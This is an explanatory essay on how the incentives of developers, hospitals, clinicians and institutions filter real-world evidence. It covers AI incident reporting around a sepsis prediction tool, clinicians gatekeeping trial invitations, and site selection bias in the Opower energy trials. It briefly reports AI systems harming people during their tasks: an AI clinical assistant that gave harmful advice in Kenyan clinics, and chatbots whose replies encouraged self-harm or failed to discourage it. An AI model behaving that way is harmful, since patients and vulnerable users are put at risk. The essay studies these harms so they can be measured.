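# How intermediaries' incentives limit the real-world evidence available about AI systems

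## How does something an AI system does become a piece of evidence?

Real-world evidence about an AI system is information about how the system behaves when people use it for ordinary work, rather than how it scored in tests before release. Few of those who want this evidence can gather it themselves. A regulator or a researcher learns what a system did because somebody closer to it noticed something, wrote it down and released the record. Any person or organisation in between is an intermediary. Intermediaries include the developer, which builds the AI model or product, the deployer, which puts the product to use, and clinicians, journalists, regulators and database editors. An intermediary is also a gatekeeper when a person, a site or an event cannot enter a dataset without its consent or action.

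The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, is a hospital tool that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives. The model reads each patient's record and produces a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff see an alert when the score crosses a threshold that the hospital has chosen. The developer is Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, and the hospital is the deployer. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic's own count that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model in August 2025.

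The tool misses a good many patients. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied it at three hospitals around Boston while it ran silently, so that no score reached the staff. At the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, it gave advance warning in 62% of 1,049 hospitalisations with sepsis. (The hospitals had not tuned it to their own patients, which would probably have helped.)

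### Six steps from a missed patient to a published case

One of the other 38% might be an elderly woman in a hospital that uses the tool. Her score stays below the threshold, so no alert appears.

That error is not yet a harm, because a nurse may see that she is confused and feverish and call a doctor anyway. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) distinguishes errors from harms in this way and gives an example from Kenyan clinics that used an AI assistant. Reviewers found actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Suppose that nobody catches the error in this woman's case, her antibiotics start six hours late, and her kidneys fail. Epic influenced this harm through the design of the model, the hospital through its choice of threshold, and the staff through what they did without an alert.

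Next, someone has to notice that she was harmed, and this is mostly up to the people at the bedside. The tool failed by not giving an alert, so there was nothing on a screen for anyone to remember, and sepsis can cause kidney failure on its own. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has studied how often hospitals overlook patient harm of any kind, whether or not AI was involved. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, staff regarded 46% of the missed events as known complications or side effects rather than harm. Hospitals found another 20% hard to distinguish from the underlying disease.

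Researchers can miss the same cases. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If both the tool and the doctors missed a patient's sepsis, the study counted her as not having it and her low score as a correct prediction.

Third, someone has to attribute the harm to the AI. A busy ward or a slow laboratory would explain late antibiotics just as well. To find out, a doctor or the hospital's safety team would have to check her past scores to see whether an alert should have fired. They may also need the developer's help, since, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, developers are the ones with complete documentation of their systems. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that even reports to regulators about AI medical devices rarely separate the AI's role from that of hardware, data transfer, workflow and the user's actions.

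The fourth step is recording the event. The deployer, in this case the hospital, controls this step because it decides which events staff must report and which questions are on the form. Several hospitals in the inspector general's study required a report only when the event led to serious injury or death. If the form has no place to mention software, staff will write "delayed antibiotics" and the link to the AI will be lost again.

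Whoever keeps the record also chooses its definitions, and the first version of the Epic model shows how much those definitions can affect reported accuracy. In 2021 *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* put the model's accuracy over 38,455 hospitalisations at 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so random scoring would give 0.5. One of the researchers, quoted in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise.

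Fifth, someone has to pass the record on. Hospital managers decide whether it leaves the hospital, and if they send it to the developer, the developer decides whether to share it further. Last, someone has to publish it. A regulator may keep it confidential, and a journalist may not think one elderly patient with failing kidneys is newsworthy. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, found that every incident had reached the record through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

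This last step also depends on how an incident is defined. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mainly on news articles, accepts an alleged "near harm". The European Union's AI Act does not include near misses in its definition of the serious incidents that companies must report. If the nurse had caught the sepsis in time, the case could have entered the database without being reportable under the Act.

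### What the losses add up to

The six steps adapt a funnel that Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) drew up for public incident databases in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Their funnel combines whether a harm occurs and whether anyone notices it into one filter, and splits publication into whether the database picks up the report and whether the report fits the database's scope. The pass rates below are invented to show the arithmetic.

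| Step | Who mostly controls it | Invented pass rate | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm occurs | Developer, deployer, staff | n/a | 1,000 |
| Someone notices it | Clinicians, patients, families | 50% | 500 |
| Someone attributes it to the AI | Clinicians, safety team, developer | 50% | 250 |
| Someone records it | Deployer | 40% | 100 |
| Someone passes it on | Deployer, developer | 30% | 30 |
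| Someone publishes it | Regulators, journalists, database editors | 50% | 15 |

None of these rates would cause a scandal on its own, but together they mean that only 15 harms in 1,000 reach the public. The inclusion probability is the chance that a given person, site or event enters a dataset, here 1.5%. Under-reporting is the share of reportable events that never reach the reporting system, so the figure depends on which system is meant. If all 1,000 harms were reportable, under-reporting would be 90% for the hospital's own records and 97% for a regulator that receives the 30 cases hospitals pass on.

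No one seems to have measured rates for the whole chain for AI, but HHS OIG has measured part of it for patient harm in general. Its investigators themselves identified 299 harm events among 770 patients on Medicare (the US public insurance programme, mainly for people over 65) who left hospital in October 2018, then asked the hospitals whether they had recorded and reported these events. Hospitals answered for 266 of them. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 49% of the 266 had never entered the hospital's reporting or surveillance systems, and for another 16% it was unclear whether they had. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* tracks external reporting of the 94 events that had entered these systems. Rules set by states or by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, required hospitals to report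 15 of these events, and hospitals reported 5. They voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79.

Of the 94 captured events, 12 (13%) went to an outside body. Those 12 are a little under 5% of the original 266. In the invented chain, 6% of events are noticed, recorded and passed on (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3). The two percentages are close by luck, and 12 events are too few to rely on. Still, the invented rates are evidently not far-fetched, and the hospitals in this study did not have the further problem of working out whether software had played a part.

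### When the loss is uneven

A heavy loss can be fairly harmless if it removes the same share of every kind of case. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 harms were late treatments and 400 were wrong treatments. If 1.5% of each kind become public, the public sees 9 late treatments and 6 wrong ones. The proportions are still right, and anyone who knew the 1.5% could divide by it to recover the original numbers. A loss rate that stays constant over time also leaves trends intact, which is why Mengesha and colleagues trust comparisons between years more than totals.

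Now suppose instead that 500 of the harms are conspicuous, such as a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose, and 500 are quiet, such as a case of sepsis that set off no alert. If the inclusion probability is 2.8% for conspicuous harms and 0.2% for quiet ones, the public sees 14 conspicuous harms and 1 quiet one. The total is still 15, but a reader would conclude that AI systems rarely cause harm by failing to raise an alert. This is selection bias, an error that arises when the cases in a dataset differ systematically from the cases it is supposed to describe. Collecting more reports through the same channels would not remove the bias, because 30 reports would still include 28 conspicuous harms and 2 quiet ones.

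A small bias at each step is enough to produce such a gap. Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases "compound multiplicatively", so a conspicuous harm that is 1.7 times as likely as an inconspicuous one to get through each of the five filters ends up about 14 times as likely to be published. They expect the best coverage for sudden, novel harms that plainly involve AI and affect well-resourced English speakers. Their example of the opposite extreme is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone ever having named the pattern.

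The hospital figures also suggest that some hospitals lose more evidence than others. Teaching hospitals missed 62% of harm events, by Becker's account, compared with 49% nationally. Ranking hospitals by recorded harm would make the ones that record the least look safer than they are.

Even a complete count of incidents would need a denominator, the amount of use, to show how often things go wrong. Mengesha and colleagues illustrate this with conversations in which Americans turn to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. They then estimated that replies that encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while the conversations themselves rose from about 4 million to 12 million. On those figures, the share of conversations that went wrong fell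 from 60% to 33%. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, but they show how database entries and total harms can rise while the rate of harm falls.

### Monitoring data, incident reports and field studies

Better testing before release would not remove the need for this kind of evidence. Tests cover anticipated failures under controlled conditions, which cannot account for real-world dynamics, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. Sidhu and colleagues add that tests can also miss deliberate attacks and unplanned uses. Hospitals also differ, as the sepsis model shows. Wong and colleagues calculated the threshold at which the tool would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each of four American health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, although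 both had tuned the model to their own past patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, and no test at Emory could have revealed this.

Evidence from after release comes in three forms. Monitoring data are measurements of a system in ordinary use, such as logs, error rates and outcomes. The sepsis scores recorded every 15 minutes are an example. Such data are valuable because they cover uneventful cases as well as bad ones, which provides a denominator for calculating error rates. However, the deployer or developer holds the data, and automatic monitoring catches only what someone has set it up to catch. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

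An incident report records a particular harm or failure involving an AI system. It can show how things went wrong, which an error rate cannot, but it has passed through the whole chain above and usually has no denominator, so it can't show how common such failures are.

In a field study, researchers decide beforehand what to measure and in whom, then follow the system in ordinary use. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one such study, a randomised trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. Earlier comparisons on written case descriptions had suggested that language models, the technology behind chatbots, could match or beat clinicians at some diagnostic tasks. In the trial, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI assistant and 2.0% of those whose clinician did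 not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Incident reports can't provide a comparison like that. But detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients, so the trial provides little evidence about rare harms. Field studies also have gatekeepers. Penda Health, which runs all 16 clinics, had to give the researchers access to them, and each clinician had to consent. In 570 of the recruited consultations, the patient saw a clinician who had not consented.

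## What do clinicians do to the evidence when they decide who is offered a trial?

In the Kenyan trial of an AI assistant, a patient could be left out of the data because the clinician on duty had not agreed to take part. Clinicians have more influence in most medical trials. The doctors, nurses and therapists already treating patients are usually the ones who know which of them meet a trial's entry criteria, and if they never mention the trial, those patients will normally not find out about it.

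Cancer researchers have counted patients along this route since the late 1990s. Their figures show fairly well how many patients are lost at each point, and more roughly how much of that loss clinicians cause.

### From diagnosis to enrolment

A cancer patient enters a treatment trial only if the hospital has one open for that type and stage of cancer, the patient meets the criteria, a clinician raises the subject, and the patient agrees. The criteria usually cover general fitness, earlier treatment and other illnesses. Thirteen American studies, covering 8,883 patients, recorded all of these steps. Nine took place in academic centres and four in community settings, where about 85% of American cancer patients are treated. The pooled results, weighted to match that share, are as follows for every 1,000 patients.

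| What happened | Patients per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The hospital had no suitable trial | 556 |
| A trial was available but the patient was ineligible | 215 |
| The patient was eligible but did not enrol | 148 |
| The patient enrolled | 81 |

More than three-quarters of patients therefore drop out before any clinician has to decide whether to invite them. (Which hospitals open trials in the first place is a large source of bias in its own right.)

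Enrolment varied widely, from 4.2% in one community study to 19.5% at a group of academic hospitals. The pooled rate was 15.9% for academic centres and 7.0% for community ones. The studies are also old, since the last of them stopped recruiting in 2012, and they may over-represent hospitals interested in research. However, HealthDay's *Patient Enrollment in Cancer Treatment Trials About 7 Percent* (2024) gives a newer national estimate of 7.1%, which is reasonably close to the studies' overall rate.

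### How many eligible patients does nobody ask?

The 148 eligible patients who did not enrol are a mixture. Some refused and others never got an invitation, and the pooled data do not separate the two. A rough estimate is still possible, because the number of patients who enrol equals the number invited multiplied by the share of invited patients who go on to enrol. Rearranged:

invited = enrolled ÷ share of invited patients who enrol

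Earlier studies found that more than half of eligible patients accept a trial when offered one. If 55% accepted here, clinicians would have invited about 147 patients to enrol 81 (81 ÷ 0.55), and would not have invited the other 82 of the 229 eligible patients (36%). Other assumptions give very different estimates.

| Share of invited patients who enrol | Invited, per 1,000 | Eligible patients nobody asked | As a share of the 229 eligible |
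|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 229 | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | 202 | 27 | 12% |
| 50% | 162 | 67 | 29% |
| 55% | 147 | 82 | 36% |
| 72% | 112 | 117 | 51% |

The 36% is a rough guess, because it combines enrolment figures from one set of patients with agreement rates from another. Hospitals that record how patients respond to invitations are probably keener on research than most, and if their patients are also more willing to take part, the estimate is too high.

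The agreement rate also depends on what counts as agreement. The 72% comes from *Video intervention increases participation of black breast cancer patients in therapeutic trials*, in which 200 patients watched a video about trials. Staff then approached all 54 patients for whom a trial was available, and 39 of them signed a consent form. Of those 39, 11 were ineligible and one withdrew, so 27 of the 54 enrolled. The study belongs in the bottom row of the table if agreement means signing a consent form, but two rows higher if it means enrolling.

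Some hospitals invite most eligible patients to join a trial. *Therapeutic Clinical Trial Eligibility and Enrollment among Women with Breast Cancer* describes a cancer centre in the American Deep South where more than half of eligible women enrolled, so staff must have invited at least that many. Black and white women enrolled at similar rates, as did rural and urban women. However, the figures include only women who were screened for a trial, so they would not show patients whose doctors never sent them for screening.

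*Views of healthcare professionals on recruiting to a psychosocial randomised controlled trial* (Aspden, Armstrong and Serfaty, 2021) cites another direct count, from an observational study in palliative care in which gatekeeping excluded 24% of patients. That figure is within the range above, although palliative staff have stronger reasons than most to leave people alone. Overall, clinicians could plausibly be failing to ask between a tenth and a half of eligible patients, depending on the hospital and the trial.

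### Why clinicians hold patients back

Clinicians deciding whether to mention a trial often guess what the patient would say. Thomas, Plant and colleagues (2015), in *Health care professionals' views of the factors influencing the decision to refer*, interviewed 27 staff, mostly physiotherapists, who could refer stroke patients to a trial of two kinds of ankle splint. They also gave most of them 60 cards with statements on them and asked which would affect their decision. Participants picked cards about the patient 153 times and cards about the professional 64 times. Fourteen people picked "Patient likes to try new things", 13 picked "Patient is very motivated", and nine picked a patient's difficulty in understanding speech. One participant rejected every card, saying that referral should depend only on the trial's own criteria.

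The staff in these interviews tended to refer the patients they expected to respond well. When they were unsure, they often made the decision themselves instead of leaving it to the patient.

Clinicians also want to protect people. *Understanding the perspectives of recruiters is key to improving randomised controlled trial* (Farrar, Elliott and colleagues, 2022) reviews 30 papers, most of them British, on how recruiters see their work. Recruiters described assessing a patient's personality, home life and motives as well as the medical facts. Nurses in particular saw themselves as the patient's advocate, and one said "we're also there to protect the patients". Colleagues with no part in the trial could also block access to patients. A mental health researcher complained that clinicians would withhold a patient's name for reasons as slight as a recent house move.

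A related fear is that inviting a patient to join a trial will damage the doctor's relationship with them. *Incentives and disincentives to participation by clinicians in randomised controlled trials* (Rendell, Merritt and Geddes, 2007) reviewed 11 observational studies and found that this fear deterred clinicians from inviting patients, but the finding rests on a single study.

Doubts about the treatment can lead clinicians to question whether the trial is a good idea at all. Randomising patients is easiest to justify when nobody knows which treatment is better, which is called equipoise. But individual clinicians often think they do know, at least for the patient in front of them. One doctor quoted by Farrar and colleagues believed that a particular treatment was probably better for younger people, and preferred to give it to them straight away. A surgeon described colleagues who left out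 eligible patients because a fracture "obviously" needed a plate or a nail. In a breast cancer trial, staff were more uneasy about patients with larger tumours and more lymph nodes involved, even when those patients were within the protocol's limits. Some practitioners instead deliberately recruited patients to get them a drug they could not otherwise have.

Workload also affects who is offered a trial. A family doctor in the same review said that depressed patients already take twice as long as others, before anyone explains a trial to them. Thomas and colleagues found that staff often forgot about recruitment when something more urgent came up. Forgetting removes patients from the data just as effectively as a deliberate decision would, and it probably removes more patients from overstretched clinics than from others.

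But clinicians' complaints about extra work do not show that the work stops them from recruiting patients. In one study covered by Rendell and colleagues, clinicians who had recruited patients were more likely than the others to say that trials involve extra work, perhaps because they had experienced it. The odds ratio was 93, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 1,902, so the estimate was too imprecise to show how large the difference was.

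*Influences on recruitment to randomised controlled trials in mental health settings* (Borschmann, Patterson and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 98 researchers who recruited patients from mental health services in England's National Health Service (NHS). About 87% had met clinicians who referred patients according to their own opinion of who was suitable rather than the trial's criteria. About 78% had met clinicians who feared for their relationship with the patient, and 95% had met clinicians who had their own views on whether the treatment worked or was appropriate.

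These percentages measure how many researchers had ever encountered the behaviour, not how many patients it affected. They also come from people whose work the gatekeepers made harder. Interviews with clinicians have the opposite weakness. Thomas and colleagues mention earlier research in which doctors and nurses felt torn between caring and recruiting but were largely unaware that this affected recruitment, and blamed patients or the organisation instead. The sources nevertheless agree that clinicians routinely apply criteria that are not in any protocol.

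### What payment changes

Recruiting patients takes time that someone has to pay for. *A Population-Based Assessment of Specialty Physician Involvement in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Klabunde, Keating and Potosky, 2011) surveyed American cancer specialists. About 57% had put at least one patient forward for a trial in the previous year, including 88% of medical oncologists, who treat cancer with drugs, but only 35% of surgeons. Even among doctors with ties to a major cancer centre or a community research programme, a third took no part. The researchers also found that financial incentives were associated with the number of patients a doctor enrolled, as quoted in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Pool of US cancer investigators needed to boost recruitment* (2011).

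This association could run in either direction. Payment may lead doctors to enrol more patients, or doctors who already enrol many may be more likely to have paid arrangements. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted in *A National Cancer Clinical Trials System for the 21st Century* (2010) that universities give trial work little weight in promotion decisions, so the incentives discourage some academics from recruiting.

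There is stronger evidence that money affects which doctors run trials. *The Rise of For-Profit Experimental Medicine* (Azoulay and Fishman, 2020) examined 85,919 contracts between trial sponsors and study sites, covering 7,735 trials from 1991 to 2003. Over roughly that period, the academic share of American sites fell from 70% to 35% as private practices and commercial research sites took over. Azoulay and Fishman attribute much of this shift to managed care, a form of health insurance that limits what doctors earn from ordinary patients. Commercial trial activity was higher in areas with more managed care, but academic trial activity hardly varied with it.

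Azoulay and Fishman checked that trials paid better by comparing sponsors' payments for 1,227 medical procedures with Medicare's fees for the same work. Sponsors paid two to three times as much on average. The link with managed care was strongest for practices with fewer than ten doctors, which counts against the rival explanation that doctors had joined larger groups whose computer systems made research cheaper.

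Payment attracts doctors whose patients might otherwise have had no access to a trial, and may also attract doctors who need the money. Either effect is likely to change the mix of patients. But the contracts cover sites rather than individual patients, so they cannot show whether paid doctors invite different patients than unpaid doctors do.

Family doctors give mixed accounts of how much money influences their decision to join trials. *Factors associated with recruitment to randomised controlled trials in general practice*, a review, concludes that money can matter but is seldom the main reason for taking part. In one of the studies it covers, 13 doctors (48%) counted payment as a reason to join and three put profit first. By contrast, *Maximising recruitment of research participants into a general practice based randomised controlled trial* reports that staff at practices in a lung diagnosis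 trial described the surgery as a business and said that participation would have been in doubt without the money.

In larger organisations, the payment may never reach the person who makes the decision. Borschmann and colleagues were told that NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and mental health services, received rewards for recruitment that seldom reached frontline staff. Staff did receive chocolates and entries in prize draws, which 71% of the researchers thought helped. In the stroke study, nobody chose the card saying that the NHS did not pay them for this extra work, though people may not like to admit to such a motive.

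Patients also notice the conflict of interest. In *Understanding recruitment challenges in Swiss oncology trials*, a focus group member suspected that doctors paid to recruit might be "just enrolling people to make money". Another had never been asked to join a trial and thought this meant the surgeon was not much interested. If doctors were paid enough to ask more patients, some of those patients could be less willing to agree.

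### Should clinicians refuse on a patient's behalf?

Staff who hold patients back from trials generally believe they are acting in the patients' interests, and sometimes they are. Aspden and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who had recruited for a trial of talking therapy for depression in people with advanced cancer. One saw little point in offering patients a therapy they might not live to benefit from, and in putting them to the trouble of arranging it. Stroke staff worried that a patient might become attached to a treatment that would end with the trial. An American primary care doctor quoted by Farrar and colleagues felt that pushing patients towards research undermined the doctor's standing as their advocate. This worry has some force, since patients trust their doctors and may find it hard to refuse them.

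The case against gatekeeping is that the decision belongs to the patient. Aspden and colleagues cite a review of palliative care research which found that patients were generally happy to be invited and disliked other people saying no for them. People with advanced cancer who had joined trials of symptom control also tended to view the experience favourably afterwards, even when their symptoms had not improved. But gatekeepers had let these people through. Patients who seemed too ill or fragile to approach had no chance to say whether they would have minded being invited.

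If staff never invite people who are close to death to join trials, later patients will also be worse off, because doctors will treat those close to death based on trials in healthier people.

The argument for protecting patients by not asking them is strongest when a clinician knows something specific, for example that a patient is in acute distress and has just asked to be left alone. It is much weaker as a justification for a general habit. One of Aspden's interviewees avoided people with "really difficult personalities", which has nothing to do with whether they could benefit or consent. Asking is also a smaller imposition than enrolling, because the patient can still refuse. In the video study, 15 of the 54 patients refused, eight of them for lack of time and five because the diagnosis had overwhelmed them. Clinicians give the same reasons for not asking, but these patients could state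 them for themselves.

A compromise is to have someone other than the clinician invite patients to join the trial. One interviewee suggested a researcher who doesn't know the patient and so would have fewer preconceptions, and Thomas and colleagues likewise recommend approaching patients as directly as possible. Better training for recruiters is another option. Clinicians would still be involved, because someone who knows the patient has to rule out cases where an approach would do real harm.

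### Does the choice of patients change the result?

There is good evidence that gatekeeping affects who enrols. Recruiters and clinicians across many specialities describe the same behaviour, and the patients clinicians favour are more motivated, easier to talk to and closer to the middle of the eligibility range than the rest. There is much less evidence that this changes the measured effect of a treatment.

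Clinicians choose whom to invite before randomisation. Even if a clinician invites only cheerful, energetic patients, the trial then assigns them at random to one of the two treatments, so the comparison remains fair for the people in the trial. The result is misleading only when someone applies it to patients who differ in a way that affects how well the treatment works.

Suppose a drug halves the risk of relapse for everyone, from 40% to 20% in high-risk patients and from 10% to 5% in low-risk patients. If eligible patients divide evenly between the two groups, the drug prevents an average of 12.5 relapses per 100 patients. Now suppose clinicians are nervous about high-risk patients, as the breast cancer staff were, and 80% of those who enrol are low-risk. Relapses in the trial will fall from 16 to 8 per 100. The trial correctly shows that the drug halves the risk, but its figure of 8 relapses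 prevented per 100 is too low for eligible patients as a whole. If the drug also worked less well in one group than in the other, the trial's estimate of the proportional reduction would be wrong too.

More generally, the error depends on how much the mix of patients in the trial differs from the mix outside it, and on how much the benefit differs between kinds of patient. If either difference is zero, there is no error. Research on gatekeeping provides a good deal of evidence about the first difference but hardly any about the second, because interviews and recruitment records do not show how the uninvited patients would have fared.

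Research on race suggests how hard the second quantity is to estimate. *Representation and Extrapolation* (Alsan, Durvasula and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 290 American drug approvals, about 80% of which lacked separate results for Black patients. Where such results existed, 98% showed no difference in benefit and 91% showed no difference in side effects. This is somewhat reassuring, but trials with few Black patients could easily miss a difference. Another review, of analyses made after drugs had reached the market, reported differences for nearly 20% of new drugs.

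The shortage of Black patients in American trials is not a direct measure of gatekeeping either. Alsan and colleagues argue that past exclusion has led Black patients to expect less from taking part, which makes them more expensive to recruit. Trial location also matters. The researchers contrast cancer trials with HIV trials, where Black patients are well represented, and point out that HIV trial networks involved the affected communities from the design stage and chose sites in and around hospitals that serve poorer patients.

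Alsan and colleagues measured how unrepresentative trials affect doctors and patients who read the results. They showed doctors profiles of invented diabetes drugs, based on real ones, and independently varied each drug's effectiveness and the share of Black people in its trials. Raising that share by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between trials) raised doctors' stated intention to prescribe by 0.11 standard deviations, about half as much as an equivalent increase in effectiveness. The effect was close to zero among doctors who did not routinely see Black patients, and rose steeply with the share of Black patients in a doctor's practice.

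The second experiment involved 275 Black and white patients with high blood pressure. Each read about a real drug and its trial at one of two sites. One site had more Black participants, but the stated effect on blood pressure was the same for both. Black patients who read about the more representative site were 20 percentage points more likely to say that the drug would work as well for them as it had in the trial. White patients' answers did not change significantly.

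These are survey answers rather than prescriptions, and asking people about race may have made them think about it more than they would in a clinic. However, some evidence comes from behaviour. Doctors who responded more strongly to representation tended to donate more when later invited to support campaigns for wider trial participation. Real drugs with more representative trials also had higher prescribing rates for Black patients.

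If the experiments are right, a trial can measure a drug's effect correctly and still be less useful for the people it left out. In the survey, doctors who treated Black patients were considerably less willing than other doctors to prescribe drugs tested in unrepresentative trials, however effective the drug was, and the gap disappeared when the trials were representative. This reluctance may be reasonable, since there is no guarantee that the results apply to their patients. Such doubts also help keep trials unrepresentative, because patients who doubt that research applies to them have less reason to join the next trial.

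## How far off can results be when institutions choose whether to be studied?

A clinician can offer a trial only if a hospital hosts it, and hospitals that host trials are not typical. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, compared them with other hospitals. Of 4,653 American hospitals, 1,722 had hosted a drug trial and 1,265 a trial of surgery or radiation. These hospitals were larger, more urban and better equipped. They had lower death rates for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, but higher rates of hospital-acquired conditions and lower patient ratings for staff communication.

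When the hospitals in a trial differ from others, the results can mislead doctors elsewhere. In the 1990s, two large trials found that surgery for a hardened artery in the neck worked fairly well, but only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates could take part. Use of the operation then nearly doubled, and research cited by Allcott found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials. Some patients at those hospitals might have done better with drugs instead of surgery.

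Site selection bias arises when the places that agree to take part in a study differ from those that do not. It is hard to measure because that requires results from the places that stayed out. Allcott was able to measure it for an American energy-saving programme because enough places eventually tested the programme for the later results to show what the early ones had missed.

### Ten sound trials and the next 101

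Opower, an American company, sends households a two-page letter on behalf of their electricity utility. The letter compares a household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in similar-sized homes and suggests ways to save. At each site a lottery decided which households got letters, so the difference in use between the two groups measures the effect. By February 2013, 58 utilities had started 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households. (A site is a group of one utility's customers, and some utilities ran several.)

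Conditions were unusually good for using results at some sites to predict results at others. The letters were much the same everywhere, only about 0.6% of households opted out in the first year, and the first ten sites alone covered 508,000 households around the country. Allcott used data on those households to predict savings at the other 101 sites, then compared the predictions with the savings measured in the later trials. One method adjusted the average for household traits that affected savings, such as electric heating and house size, and the other gave extra weight to households like those at the later sites.

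| Sites | Average cut in electricity use, first year |
|---|---|
| First ten, measured | 1.67% |
| Next 101, predicted by adjusting for traits | 1.92% |
| Next 101, predicted by reweighting | 1.66% |
| Next 101, measured | 1.26% |

The predictions were about 50% and 30% too high. Anyone planning a national programme with them would have overstated its first-year savings by $920 million or $560 million.

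Each trial compared similar households at its own site and gave a sound estimate of the effect there. Repeating the trial did not remove the error. Each of the first 11 sites saved at least 1.34%, which must have looked like strong confirmation, but 67 of the next 100 saved less than that. Allcott quotes a 2014 article's claim that Opower had "consistently achieved energy savings of around 2 percent". In the academic experiment that inspired the programme, researchers hung cards on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, and the effects were three to six times as large as at Opower's first ten sites.

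Adjusting for household traits made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes and were more common at the later sites, so the method predicted that those sites would do better than the first ten. They did worse, for reasons the household data did not capture.

### Why the most responsive customers came first

Part of the decline happened within utilities. Many started with the customers who used the most electricity, because these had more to cut and compared badly with their neighbours, and extended the letters to other customers if they worked. On average, each new site at a utility saved 0.09 percentage points less than the one before it, and much of that drop was associated with lower electricity use at the later sites. Starting with heavy users was a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it meant that early results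 tended to overstate what later sites would save.

Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were also more likely to sign up, partly because their states tended to require energy-saving programmes. Customers in those areas responded more strongly to the letters. Local attitudes therefore affected both whether a trial took place and how well the letters worked.

Ownership also affected the results. Investor-owned utilities have little reason to help customers buy less electricity unless the law requires it. Few joined at the start, but more did after the early trials had gone well and states had tightened their rules. Their customers saved about half a percentage point less than customers of cooperatives and other non-profit utilities, perhaps because they paid less attention to what their utility sent them. By 2013, 74% of Opower's partners were investor-owned, compared with 15%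 of other large utilities. Ownership therefore raised average savings at the first ten sites relative to later ones, but by 2013 it lowered the partners' average relative to utilities nationally.

Allcott had suspected two further influences, but the evidence for them is weaker. Large utilities were more likely to join and seemed to save slightly less, which would have worked against the general pattern. This may be because people in cities are less likely to know their neighbours. Utilities' other energy-saving programmes had no clear effect on savings.

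Little of the early selection among utilities was deliberate. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities, some through personal connections, and went ahead with the first ten that agreed. Neither the company nor the utilities knew much about where the letters would work best. A large bias can therefore arise even when nobody hides a bad result or chooses a site to make the results look good.

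The utility traits Allcott measured explain just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites. Extrapolating the simple average of the 111 trials to a national programme gives first-year savings of $1.80 billion. Adjusting for those traits lowers the estimate to $1.45 billion, which may still be too high because most of the decline remains unexplained.

### Would more sites or cheaper data have helped?

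Adding more trials would have reduced the error only slowly. Allcott tried to predict the average result across all 111 sites from subsets of them. Small random samples were fairly accurate. When sites were added in the order they had joined, the prediction did not come close to that accuracy until all but 10 to 30 were included, because the last to join had some of the weakest results. Adjusting for site traits was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and was still less accurate than random selection with more.

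Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) point out in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* that a study often has fewer sites than there are site traits that change the effect, so the data cannot separate the influence of one trait from another. Their method gives a range of possible effects at a new site, and the range depends on the researcher's assumptions. They illustrate it with microcredit experiments from several countries, leaving out one country at a time and estimating its range from the others.

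Replacing randomised trials with cheaper data from many more places would have been a mistake for Opower. At the first ten sites, comparing electricity use before and after the letters suggested savings of 2.92%, while the trials showed 1.67%. Adjusting for trends at other utilities in the same state barely reduced the error. It was about twice as large as the error in the worse of the two predictions for the later sites.

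That result may not hold elsewhere. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) points out that an unrepresentative trial can be further from the truth than an observational study of the right population. Opower's letters had a small effect on energy use, which also varies with the weather and the economy, so before-and-after comparisons are especially weak in that case. An error rate that a hospital can check directly might be much easier to measure without a trial.

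### When most institutions refuse

Opower's late joiners eventually ran trials, but most of the places that refused to join the best-known American evaluation of job training never produced comparable results.

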